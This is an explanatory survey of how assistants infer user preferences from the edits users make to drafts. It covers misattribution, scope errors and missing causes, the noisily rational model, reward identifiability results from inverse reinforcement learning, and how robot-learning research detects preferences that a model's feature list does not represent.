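# Inferring what users want from the edits they make, and how the wrong cause gets the credit

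## What an edit shows and what it leaves open

Learning from edits adapts an assistant to one person using the changes that person makes to its drafts. The assistant, today usually a large language model, writes a draft, and the user edits it before using it. The system then compares the two texts, infers what the user wanted, and tries to write the next draft accordingly. Comparing the texts is easy, but the reason for a change is hard to infer because it usually appears in neither text and several reasons tend to fit.

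Take an email to a client. The assistant drafts 300 words, which open with a joke about the weather, ask after the client's holiday, announce in a cheerful paragraph that the order will ship on Friday, and then turn to the invoice. The user deletes the joke, the question and the cheerful paragraph, and sends the 90 words that remain. The email is now shorter and more formal. At least four explanations fit:

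- The user likes short emails.
- The user wants a formal tone with clients, and does not mind length.
- The order will not ship on Friday. The user was removing a false statement, and the jokes no longer suited the news.
- The user had two minutes before a meeting, and deleting paragraphs was the quickest way to something fit to send.

These explanations call for different behaviour next time. If the first is true, every later email should be short. If the third is true, the assistant should check its shipping dates and keep its style the same. If the fourth is true, there may be nothing to learn.

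The hurried user is a realistic case. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people revised machine-written summaries for an audience of children or of managers. Many only cut sentences and rephrased nothing, and in one of the three conditions all eight participants seemed to work this way. Participants worked for pay or course credit and were told not to take too long, so the study probably overstates how often people take such shortcuts with their own emails. The language model that inferred preferences from these edits correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded very little about which parts were cut or why. The note also gave no lengths, so later summaries did not get shorter.

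### Three ways of going wrong

Suppose the user wanted formality. Then the loss of 210 words was an incidental change, meaning that the edit shortened the email but the user did not care about length. A learner that attributes the edit to length concludes that this user likes short emails. When another client sends six questions about a contract, the assistant writes a three-line reply that answers only two of the questions. This error is called misattribution, which means inferring a preference other than the one that caused the edit.

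Researchers have studied the same problem in robots that learn when a person pushes their arm. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that people find it hard to correct only one aspect of a many-jointed arm's motion, so a robot that learns from every aspect of a push also learns things the person didn't mean to teach, which they call "unintended learning". In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe a person dragging the arm away from a laptop, which also moves it further from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In one of their experiments, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. When the corrections changed the robot's motion, none of the models they tried learned that only the laptop mattered; all of them marked the area around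 both objects as one to avoid. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so clumsy users don't explain the failure. One model came close to the right answer when the correction moved the laptop and left the robot's path fixed, because only one thing had changed.

An assistant can also infer a preference correctly but apply it in contexts where the user does not hold it. This is a scope error. Suppose the assistant correctly infers that a user wants short, formal emails to clients. The user later asks for a note to a friend whose father has died, and the assistant writes two stiff sentences ending in "Kind regards".

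Language models make scope errors even when they are told a preference and don't have to infer it. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a memory of user preferences, such as a humorous tone, and had them write to formal recipients. One loan application greeted the bank's loan officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Depending on the model, 38% to 86% of the preferences that did not belong in a message ended up in it. Instructions account for part of this, since a prompt to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the worst model's rate to 13%.

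Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) pairs situations with the same preference and request, where the preference suits only one of the two. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. Some of these failures are debatable, since a real coffee obsessive might welcome that advice. Still, two people who judged a revised sample of 200 pairs agreed 99% of the time on where the preference applied. A system that learns from edits has to find the preference and also judge where it applies.

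The third error occurs when the true reason for an edit lies outside the learner's hypothesis space, which is the set of possible preferences among which it chooses. Such a reason is called a missing cause. If the set contains only matters of style, the false shipping date is a missing cause. The learner then attributes the edit to whichever style features changed, which does more harm than learning nothing. As a result, the next draft is short and formal, and it gets the shipping date wrong again.

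Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with a robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Each participant corrected the robot once, and the researchers varied which features the robot knew about. A correction aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known features by a non-negligible amount, so a robot that learned from every correction in the same way learned things nobody had meant to teach.

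In real use, missing causes can be very common. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits from 30,000 patient visits in which software had drafted the clinician's notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain something that the software's inputs do not support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague. Style cannot explain such an edit, and a model that imitates it learns to make up lab results. In their experiments on partly synthetic hospital summaries, training on the raw edits increased unsupported content. The 45% estimate comes from a single product, in a profession where the user routinely has information the software lacks, and the rate may well be lower for email. Haste is also a missing cause, but an unusual one, because an edit made differently when the user is late for a meeting does not reflect a preference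 about emails.

The errors overlap because, when the true cause of an edit isn't among those considered, one of the others usually gets the credit. But they need different remedies. Dividing the credit more carefully between length and formality helps only if one of them is the true reason for the edit.

Breaking an edit into parts and explaining each part separately would help. Jeong and colleagues define an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that one intention accounts for. By that definition, deleting the joke and deleting the shipping date may be two atomic edits. But splitting an edit this way requires guessing the intentions first, and their study used a language model to do that.

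### Notation and the noisily rational model

Most work on the problem shares some basic mathematics. The context, x, is everything the assistant can see about the task when it writes, such as the request, the client's last message and the recipient's name. The assistant writes a draft, y, and the user edits it into y′. The shipping delay is not part of x, because only the user knows about it.

A feature is a measurable property of an output, for example its length, its formality or its use of bullet points. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features, and give each a weight, w₁, w₂ and so on, for how much the user cares about it and in which direction. The reward, meaning how much the user wants this output in this context, is the weighted sum:

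r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

In this notation a preference is a set of weights, though some systems store a description in words instead. The features depend on the context as well as the text, so they can limit a preference's scope. "Formal with clients", for example, needs a feature that is high only when the text is formal and the recipient is a client. A learner with only a general formality feature cannot represent that preference, so it makes scope errors from the start.

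The weights are in the user's head, so the learner needs some assumption about how weights lead to behaviour. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, which has long served in psychology and economics as well as in AI. People choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for many kinds of human feedback. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C is

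P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the one that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best.

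For an edit, the simplest set of options has two members, the draft and the edited version. The formula then reduces to

P(y′ over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(x, y′) − r(x, y)])).

Bayesian updating works backward from the edit to the weights. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible set of weights and multiplies it by the probability that a user with those weights would have made this edit. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

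In a made-up example for the client email, brevity and formality are scored from 0 to 1, the edit raises both from 0.2 to 0.8, and β is 5. A user who cares only about brevity, with weight 1, gains 0.6 in reward and prefers the edited version with probability 0.95. The probability is the same for a user who cares only about formality, but it is 0.05 for one who likes long emails, with a weight of −1 on brevity. The edit is therefore evidence against a preference for long emails, by about twenty to one, but it doesn't change the learner's odds between brevity and formality. The learner gives no probability to the false shipping date as the reason for the edit, because no feature represents it.

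Lowering β helps with the hurried user up to a point, because the learner then draws weaker conclusions from each edit. But a low β describes somebody who errs at random, whereas the people Gröner and Chiou observed erred in a particular direction, by cutting.

### From observed behaviour to edited text

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is an older problem than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem of finding a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. They noted that the answer is not unique, and called this "degeneracy". For example, if the reward is zero for everything, any behaviour is optimal.

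An edited email is seldom the best email the user could have written. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, therefore asked less of the user, who only has to return something somewhat better than the system's output. A person correcting a machine translation is one of their examples. Their basic algorithm adds the change in each feature to that feature's weight:

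w ← w + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)

In the client email example, the update raises the weights on brevity and formality by 0.6 each, whichever of the two the user wanted. With good enough feedback, the average gap between the system's outputs and the best possible ones provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The weights may still be wrong, because this guarantee covers only the outputs.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to objectives that people write down. The method it introduced treats each objective as evidence of what its writer wants in the situations the writer had in mind.

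Researchers began to study edits to text written by language models as a separate subject in 2024. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, aimed to reduce the total edit distance, which sums the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each draft into its edited version. Their method, CIPHER, infers the user's preferences and stores them as short written descriptions. They tested it on a simulated user, a language model given a hidden preference and told to edit drafts to fit it. They acknowledge that edits can have "diverse interpretations" and that people write differently to family and to colleagues. But their framework assumes that the hidden preference causes every edit in a round, so it can't attribute an edit to the shipping date or the meeting. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024),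 in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, applied the 2012 approach to language models, again treating the edited version as an improvement and not as an ideal answer.

Developers commonly adapt language models by paying annotators to compare pairs of answers. Edits are appealing largely because they avoid this cost. They are what Tucker and colleagues call a byproduct of use, and need no extra labelling. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) add in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users' edits should be reasonably good because users have a stake in the result.

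That argument supports the edited text better than it supports the lesson drawn from the edit. Someone with a client waiting wants to get the email right and has no reason to make the edit informative, so they won't put the joke back in just to show that the shipping date was the only problem.

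## How much edits can reveal in principle

Suppose the user from the client email goes on to edit a thousand more drafts to clients, and every edit makes the text one unit shorter and one unit more formal. Keep the noisily rational model and set β to 1. Write w₁ for the weight on brevity and w₂ for the weight on formality. The chance that the user prefers the edited version is then 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₁ + w₂])), and three quite different users come out the same:

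| Weights (brevity, formality) | Edit makes the text shorter and more formal | Edit makes the text shorter but less formal |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All thousand edits belong in the middle column. As with the single edit earlier, they leave the odds between the three users exactly as they were in the prior. More edits give a closer estimate of the sum w₁ + w₂, but no information about how it divides between the two weights. Even the signs are undetermined, since weights of (5, −3), which describe somebody who dislikes formality and likes brevity even more, also predict 0.88.

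The users differ in the last column. If the user once prefers a version that is shorter but less formal, the odds of (2, 0) against (0, 2) rise by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or about 7. A second such choice raises the factor to about 55. Even a thousand edits of the other kind could not separate the two users this well, but a learner that sees only client emails may wait a long time for an edit that does. It needs contexts in which shorter versions tend to be less formal, such as a quick message to a colleague, or a letter of complaint in which the formal phrases take up room. The assistant can also create such cases by choosing which drafts to write.

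A message to a colleague helps explain the client emails only if the user has the same weights in both. A learner that pooled the two would draw the wrong conclusions about someone who is brief with colleagues and formal with clients.

The problem grows with the number of features. Each edit gives information about one combination of weights, the one that matches the changes it made, so learning n weights requires edits that change the features in n independent ways. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same counting argument to show when it is impossible to recover a player's exact reward from play.

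*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the problem as one of causal inference, which requires that every combination of features have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects. Real features rarely overlap that completely, but when two of them almost always occur together, the learner needs a lot of data to separate their effects. For example, work-related requests tend to get formal answers, so topic and tone often vary together.

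They add a second condition, that no hidden factor may influence both the texts a person sees and the person's preferences among them. This condition can easily fail when people write their own requests. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also tend to prefer such answers. A learner can misread one person's edits in a similar way. If somebody writes to clients mostly in the ten minutes before meetings, the learner may mistake what they do in a hurry for what they want when writing to clients.

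Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if a logistic model can describe a person's choices, fitting it to unlimited comparisons recovers the right probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data. With edits, each pair is a draft and the user's revision of it. The same limit therefore applies, because a model could predict every one of these choices and still be wrong about two texts that the user has never compared.

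Such a model will sometimes have to guess, for example when the next message can be short or formal but not both. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a bound for this situation, in which two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions. For any procedure that relies on the records, the probabilities of acting correctly in each world add up to at most one. The procedure therefore errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't change this. A reliable statement from the user, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds would resolve the ambiguity.

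### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Theorists call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Most of their results come from inverse reinforcement learning, where a person takes a series of actions and each action changes the state. Editing fits this description. The state is the text so far, and the actions are to delete, insert, rewrite or press send. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action in every state.

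*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a set of linear inequalities, one group for each action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P_a contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under action a, and P_π contains the same probabilities when the person follows their own policy. I is the identity matrix, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The condition requires the action the person takes to lead to at least as much total reward as any other. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition. To choose among the rewards that satisfy it, Ng and Russell suggested the one under which the observed policy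 beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives the learner an answer, but a wide margin is no evidence that the person holds that reward.

Some of the surviving rewards differ from the true one in a systematic way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that if each state s is given any number Φ(s), called its potential, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which policy is best, because the potentials of the states in between cancel out. For example, if there is no discounting and the user gains an imaginary point for each paragraph they cut but loses all the points on pressing send, the total is zero whichever paragraphs they cut. The user therefore edits exactly as before, and a learner could conclude that they enjoy cutting without ever seeing an edit that contradicts this. Apart from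 multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential terms of this form is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

Recent work extends this to people who choose noisily. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that their choices determine rewards only up to a potential that depends on the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also vary freely in situations the person never reaches. The second gap is probably the bigger problem for a system that learns from edits, since a user may never have seen or written a casual draft.

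Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what an unlimited supply of each of several kinds of data would still leave undetermined about the reward function (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). "Noisy" here means noisily rational with a known β.

| Kind of data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Every change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
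| Noisily rational behaviour | Changes by a potential, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Changes by a potential that is equal at every starting point, and rewards for steps out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of any fragments | The scale of the reward and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything about the possible steps except the order of their rewards and which are zero |

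Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. Someone who always picks the shorter email shows only that they like it better, whereas someone who picks it 88% of the time shows that its reward is higher by 2. Systematic mistakes can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an optimist whose risky choice reveals a preference that a rational person's cautious choice would not. But Skalse and colleagues stress that their result about noise depends heavily on its exact form and on seeing each pair many times, and users rarely edit the same draft twice.

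Edits are a kind of comparison, so they belong near the favourable end of this table. But the favourable rows assume that the person compares every possible pair, and the thousand client emails cover far fewer.

An undetermined reward need not do any harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest checking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the task at hand. For the next client email, something short and formal satisfies all three sets of weights in the first table, so the assistant can leave the question open. The ambiguity can matter when circumstances change. Suppose two users each have clients of whom half reply within the hour. One user values sending an email at 1 whatever happens, and the other values a quick reply at 2 and a slow one at 0. Sending an email is worth an average of 1 to both users, so they behave alike. With a new client who replies quickly nine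 times in ten, it is worth 1 to the first user and an average of 1.8 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the odds of the outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value for an action. The proof needs rewards that depend on what happens after the action, as they do in this example.

Changed circumstances are also the remedy, if the learner can observe behaviour in them. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that new environments can remove from ambiguity that no observation can. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes behaviour, so this ambiguity hardly matters. No amount of observation can rule out a constant reward either. The remaining ambiguity, which they call "experimental unidentifiability", depends on which environments the learner observes.

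In one example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller one at square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent goes to y, the experimenter learns that y matters and roughly how much.

If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the error allowed. The method first compares states to find the best and the worst. In every other state, it then offers the agent a gamble between those two and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent between gambling and staying put. Amin and Singh concede that such freedom is unrealistic, so they also simulated a ten-by-ten grid where the experimenter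 could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a similar result for noisy behaviour. Observing behaviour under the same reward, either in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors, determines that reward up to a constant. A learner may not even need to recover the reward fully. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward learned from varied enough environments can carry over to new environments even if part of the reward remains unknown.

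Asking a different kind of question can help as much as changing the environment. An ordinary edit gives the learner only a choice between two texts. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that choices between two options cannot reveal how a person's rewards for different options vary together, while choices of the best out of three can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that give each answer an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons alone cannot determine the average or the spread, but both can be determined if the learner also knows how likely each answer is to clear two fixed thresholds of quality.

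### Wants and abilities

Everything so far assumes a particular model of how people act on their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, and most of what could be inferred with it no longer can be. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Behaviour constrains R and p only in combination, because p(R) must equal the observed policy π.

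Many pairs satisfy this. For the user who keeps deleting jokes from client emails, they include:

- The user wants formal emails and is reasonably good at getting them.
- The user wants nothing at all and deletes jokes by reflex.
- The user wants precisely to make the edits they make, and succeeds every time.
- The user wants jokes in client emails and does the opposite of what would achieve it.

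Any reward fits the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the person's policy π. Observing the person in more contexts does not resolve the ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever policy the assistant then adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the assistant's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

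The logistic model has a small version of the same gap. β and the weights enter it only as a product, so a user with β = 1 and weights (2, 0) behaves exactly like one with β = −1 and weights (−2, 0), and the first table in this section would be the same for both. The second user likes long emails but consistently chooses against that preference. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds the same problem with groups of raters of unknown reliability, where the data depend only on each rater's reliability multiplied by the difference in reward.

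Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out a user who wants jokes and always removes them, even though such a user sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must yield π when run, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The reflex planner and the reward for doing whatever π does each need only a line or two more than that program, so both are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner takes one short instruction, so a user who wants jokes and always fails is about as simple an explanation as one who wants formal writing and mostly succeeds.

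They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers. A sensible explanation must label this as a bias, give its size, and include that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This half of the argument is a conjecture, and the weaker half. If people's actual wants and habits produce their behaviour, the sensible account may be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, even if it is long. The argument may also prove too much. A law that merely lists every event could "explain" the history of the universe, yet simplicity still seems useful for finding physical laws. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because even if one of the two programs is a little shorter, nothing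 guarantees that it's the one with the right sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. They don't see this as hopeless, because people must share such assumptions to judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for a modest set of assumptions that would be enough to infer what a person wants. Assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks isn't enough, because the reversed pair (opposite wants combined with planning that works against them) also fits that assumption. Adding the assumption that the person is close to optimal rules out the reversed pair, as does already knowing what they want in some of the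 tasks. The researchers tried both additions on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, who moved around small grids. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the researchers then inferred the rewards. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from the network's own inaccuracy. Better networks might make the gain larger than the loss today, but they would still need the extra assumption.

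Evidence from outside the behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we knew the procedure she used to decide and what its parts meant. For an edit, the closest equivalent might be a comment beside the deleted paragraph, or a record that the user opened the order-tracking page just before deleting it. Treating either as evidence of the user's reason still requires some trust that people mean what they write and act on what they look up.

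*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more optimistic reply. Many of our values serve other values, so a learner that knows some of them can work out others it has never observed. For example, a user who wants clients to trust the company presumably wants the shipping date to be right. This is a good way to infer more from a few observations, but the argument still applies, because the method assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends.

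### What an edit learner takes for granted

A logistic model with a positive β and a short list of features, such as brevity and formality, excludes three kinds of strange user from the start. The positive β rules out the user who always works against their own wishes. The model also ties every choice to a reward, which rules out the user who acts by reflex. It can't represent a user who wants to make exactly these edits and no others, because no weighting of brevity and formality expresses that desire.

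Misra and colleagues explicitly assume that β is positive and known, and that the user has at least a small chance of turning any draft into the best possible response. The hurried participants in Gröner and Chiou's study would not meet the second condition, because they only cut sentences and so could not add missing information that the client needs. Shivaswamy and Joachims's weaker assumption, that each edit improves the draft somewhat, could still hold.

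Learners often assume, too, that only a few things matter to a person. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a version of this assumption on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Their method finds a few relevant dimensions, describes each in words, and steers the preference model towards them, which improved its predictions of held-out choices. Better prediction doesn't prove that the model credited the right dimension. For the thousand client emails, favouring a single cause would rule out the weights (1, 1) and (5, −3) but wouldn't decide between brevity and formality.

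The list of features is an assumption, and more data will not correct it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when a logistic model can't represent a person's choices, training still leads it to the closest fit available, averaged over the pairs in the data. So however many edits the learner is trained on, it will continue to attribute to style the effect of a cause missing from the list, such as the false shipping date.

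## Listing the possible reasons for an edit

A learner that uses Bayesian updating divides a fixed total of probability among the reasons on its list. A reason missing from the list gets none, so the probability it should have had goes to the listed reasons.

Suppose the assistant considers three reasons for the edit to the client email: the user likes brevity, the user wants formality with clients, or the draft contained a factual error. Each reason has a prior probability and a likelihood, which is how probable this edit would be if that reason were correct. Somebody who wants formality would probably delete the joke, the question and the cheerful paragraph, whereas somebody correcting a date would usually just change the date. The numbers below are invented, and Bayesian updating gives the fourth column.

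| Reason | Prior | Likelihood of the edit | Probability after the edit | The same, with formality left off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Formality with clients | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.63 | – |
| Factual correction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Leaving formality off the list raises the priors of the other two reasons to 0.67 and 0.33. The evidence is the same, and brevity is still six times as probable as a factual correction, but the assistant is now fairly sure of brevity instead of thinking it probably wrong. More edits make this worse. After a second edit with the same likelihoods, the probability of brevity falls to 0.20 on the full list and rises to 0.95 on the short one.

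Averaged over the priors, the edit has a probability of 0.38 under the full list and 0.23 under the short list, so the omission makes the prediction worse. But a learner with only the short list can't make that comparison, and 0.23 isn't suspicious on its own. In practice, any particular edit is very improbable because there are so many ways to change 300 words.

Fixing this by adding an entry for "none of these" is harder than it looks, because the learner then needs a likelihood for edits made for unlisted reasons. If the new entry has a prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.6, it has the same effect as listing formality, and the probability of brevity returns to 0.32. If the likelihood is 0.05, the probability of brevity falls only to 0.75.

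### Noticing that no listed reason fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues approach this problem through β, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational model. Designers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the weights:

b′(w, β) = P(u | w, β)·b(w, β) / Σ P(u | w̄, β̄)·b(w̄, β̄)

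Here u is the person's input, b and b′ are the robot's beliefs before and after it, and the sum runs over every combination of weights and β. If some set of weights makes the input look close to the person's best option, the belief moves towards those weights with a high β. If the input looks like a poor choice under every set of weights, a low β explains it best, because at a low β people do almost anything. β therefore measures how well any objective the robot knows can explain the input, and the researchers call it "situational confidence". They fix the overall size of the weights at 1 because larger weights would otherwise have the same effect as a higher β.

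At β = 0, the input is equally probable under every set of weights, so the robot's belief about the weights does not change. This is the right response when the real cause is missing from the robot's list. If β is below some threshold for every set of weights, the robot can also stop and ask what the person meant.

The researchers first tested this on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot considered 19 sets of weights on three features (efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature represented, the robot's belief spread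 over all the sets of weights at the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations made the robot even more certain that β was low.

There were also false alarms, in which a demonstration looked poorly explained although the robot knew the relevant feature. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal motion was to lower the cup to table height at once and slide it along, but most people lowered it gradually. Only all 12 demonstrations together pointed clearly to the right weights. A low β can therefore mean that the learner has the right reason but measures it with the wrong formula. An assistant that measures formality by counting contractions might well have the same problem.

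A push has to be interpreted while the arm is moving, and the joint update is too slow for that. The robot instead estimates β from how efficient the push was. It works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, u, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people mind effort. Pushing the arm straight down takes the least effort to bring the cup closer to the table, so the difference is small and β̂ is high. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup a little wastes effort if lowering was the aim, so the person probably wanted something else.

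This idea has a rough equivalent for text, though the study covers only robot arms. Rewriting every sentence to end up with 20 fewer words takes far more work than brevity requires, so a learner that lists only brevity should count the edit as evidence of a reason it hasn't listed. This check would miss the problem in the client email, however. Deleting three passages is about the easiest way to cut 210 words, so brevity looks like a good explanation even if the user was removing a false date.

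To test whether β̂ separates known from missing features, the researchers computed it for their experiment with single corrections, which involved 12 more people. It was significantly higher when the robot's list contained the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The robot can use the distribution of β̂ in each case to estimate the probability that one of its features explains a new push, and it updates its weights less when that probability is low. In effect, this adds a "none of these" entry to the list, with a likelihood that comes largely from data.

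Another 12 people used both this robot and one with a fixed β. The robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the researchers tested each fault with and without the relevant feature available to the robot. They measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path it should have taken. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since they move further when the robot learns something wrong and has to unlearn it.

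| Measure | Overall effect of estimating β | When the feature was missing | When the robot knew the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058 | Lower (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights travelled | F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001 | Shorter (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also rated the robot that estimated β as doing less unintended learning, such as spoiling parts of the task that had been right (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly.

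Estimating β therefore did little harm when the list of reasons was adequate and prevented damage when it wasn't, but it did not supply the missing reason. An assistant with this ability would no longer respond to an edit about the false shipping date by shortening its emails, but it would still get the date wrong.

Applying this method to edits raises two problems. The researchers calibrated the robot using pushes whose purpose they knew, because they had told people what to correct. An assistant would need a collection of edits with known reasons. The method also can't tell whether a reason is missing from the list or the model of the person is wrong. A hurried user whose edits follow no listed preference might produce the same low β as a user whose preference isn't on the list.

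### When a wrong reason fits well

The check failed in one case. People again kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot still had no feature for, but they started from a different position. From there, some paths that led away from the body also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that the people who took them were avoiding the laptop. Others ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that kept clear of their bodies, and the robot's confidence correctly stayed low for them. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made the laptop explanation somewhat more probable, but the robot was less confident in it than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

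Everyone in this experiment had the same aim, but whether the robot detected that their reason was missing from its list depended on the route they happened to take. β measures whether some listed reason fits, and distance from the laptop fits if it rises and falls with distance from the person's body. The mistake may be harmless while the laptop and the person are on the same side, because avoiding one also avoids the other. But once somebody moves the laptop, the robot may carry hot coffee past the person's chest.

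The same thing can happen with edits. Suppose brevity is the only feature on the list, every edit changes the length by one unit, and the user cares only about formality. If half of the edits make the text shorter, the best-fitting β is 0, so the learner correctly gives brevity no weight. If nine in ten make it shorter, because formal versions tend to be shorter, the best-fitting β is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which would describe a user who fairly reliably prefers short emails. With the thousand client emails, the estimate rises without limit. As the correlation gets stronger, the estimate grows and fewer edits can reveal the mistake.

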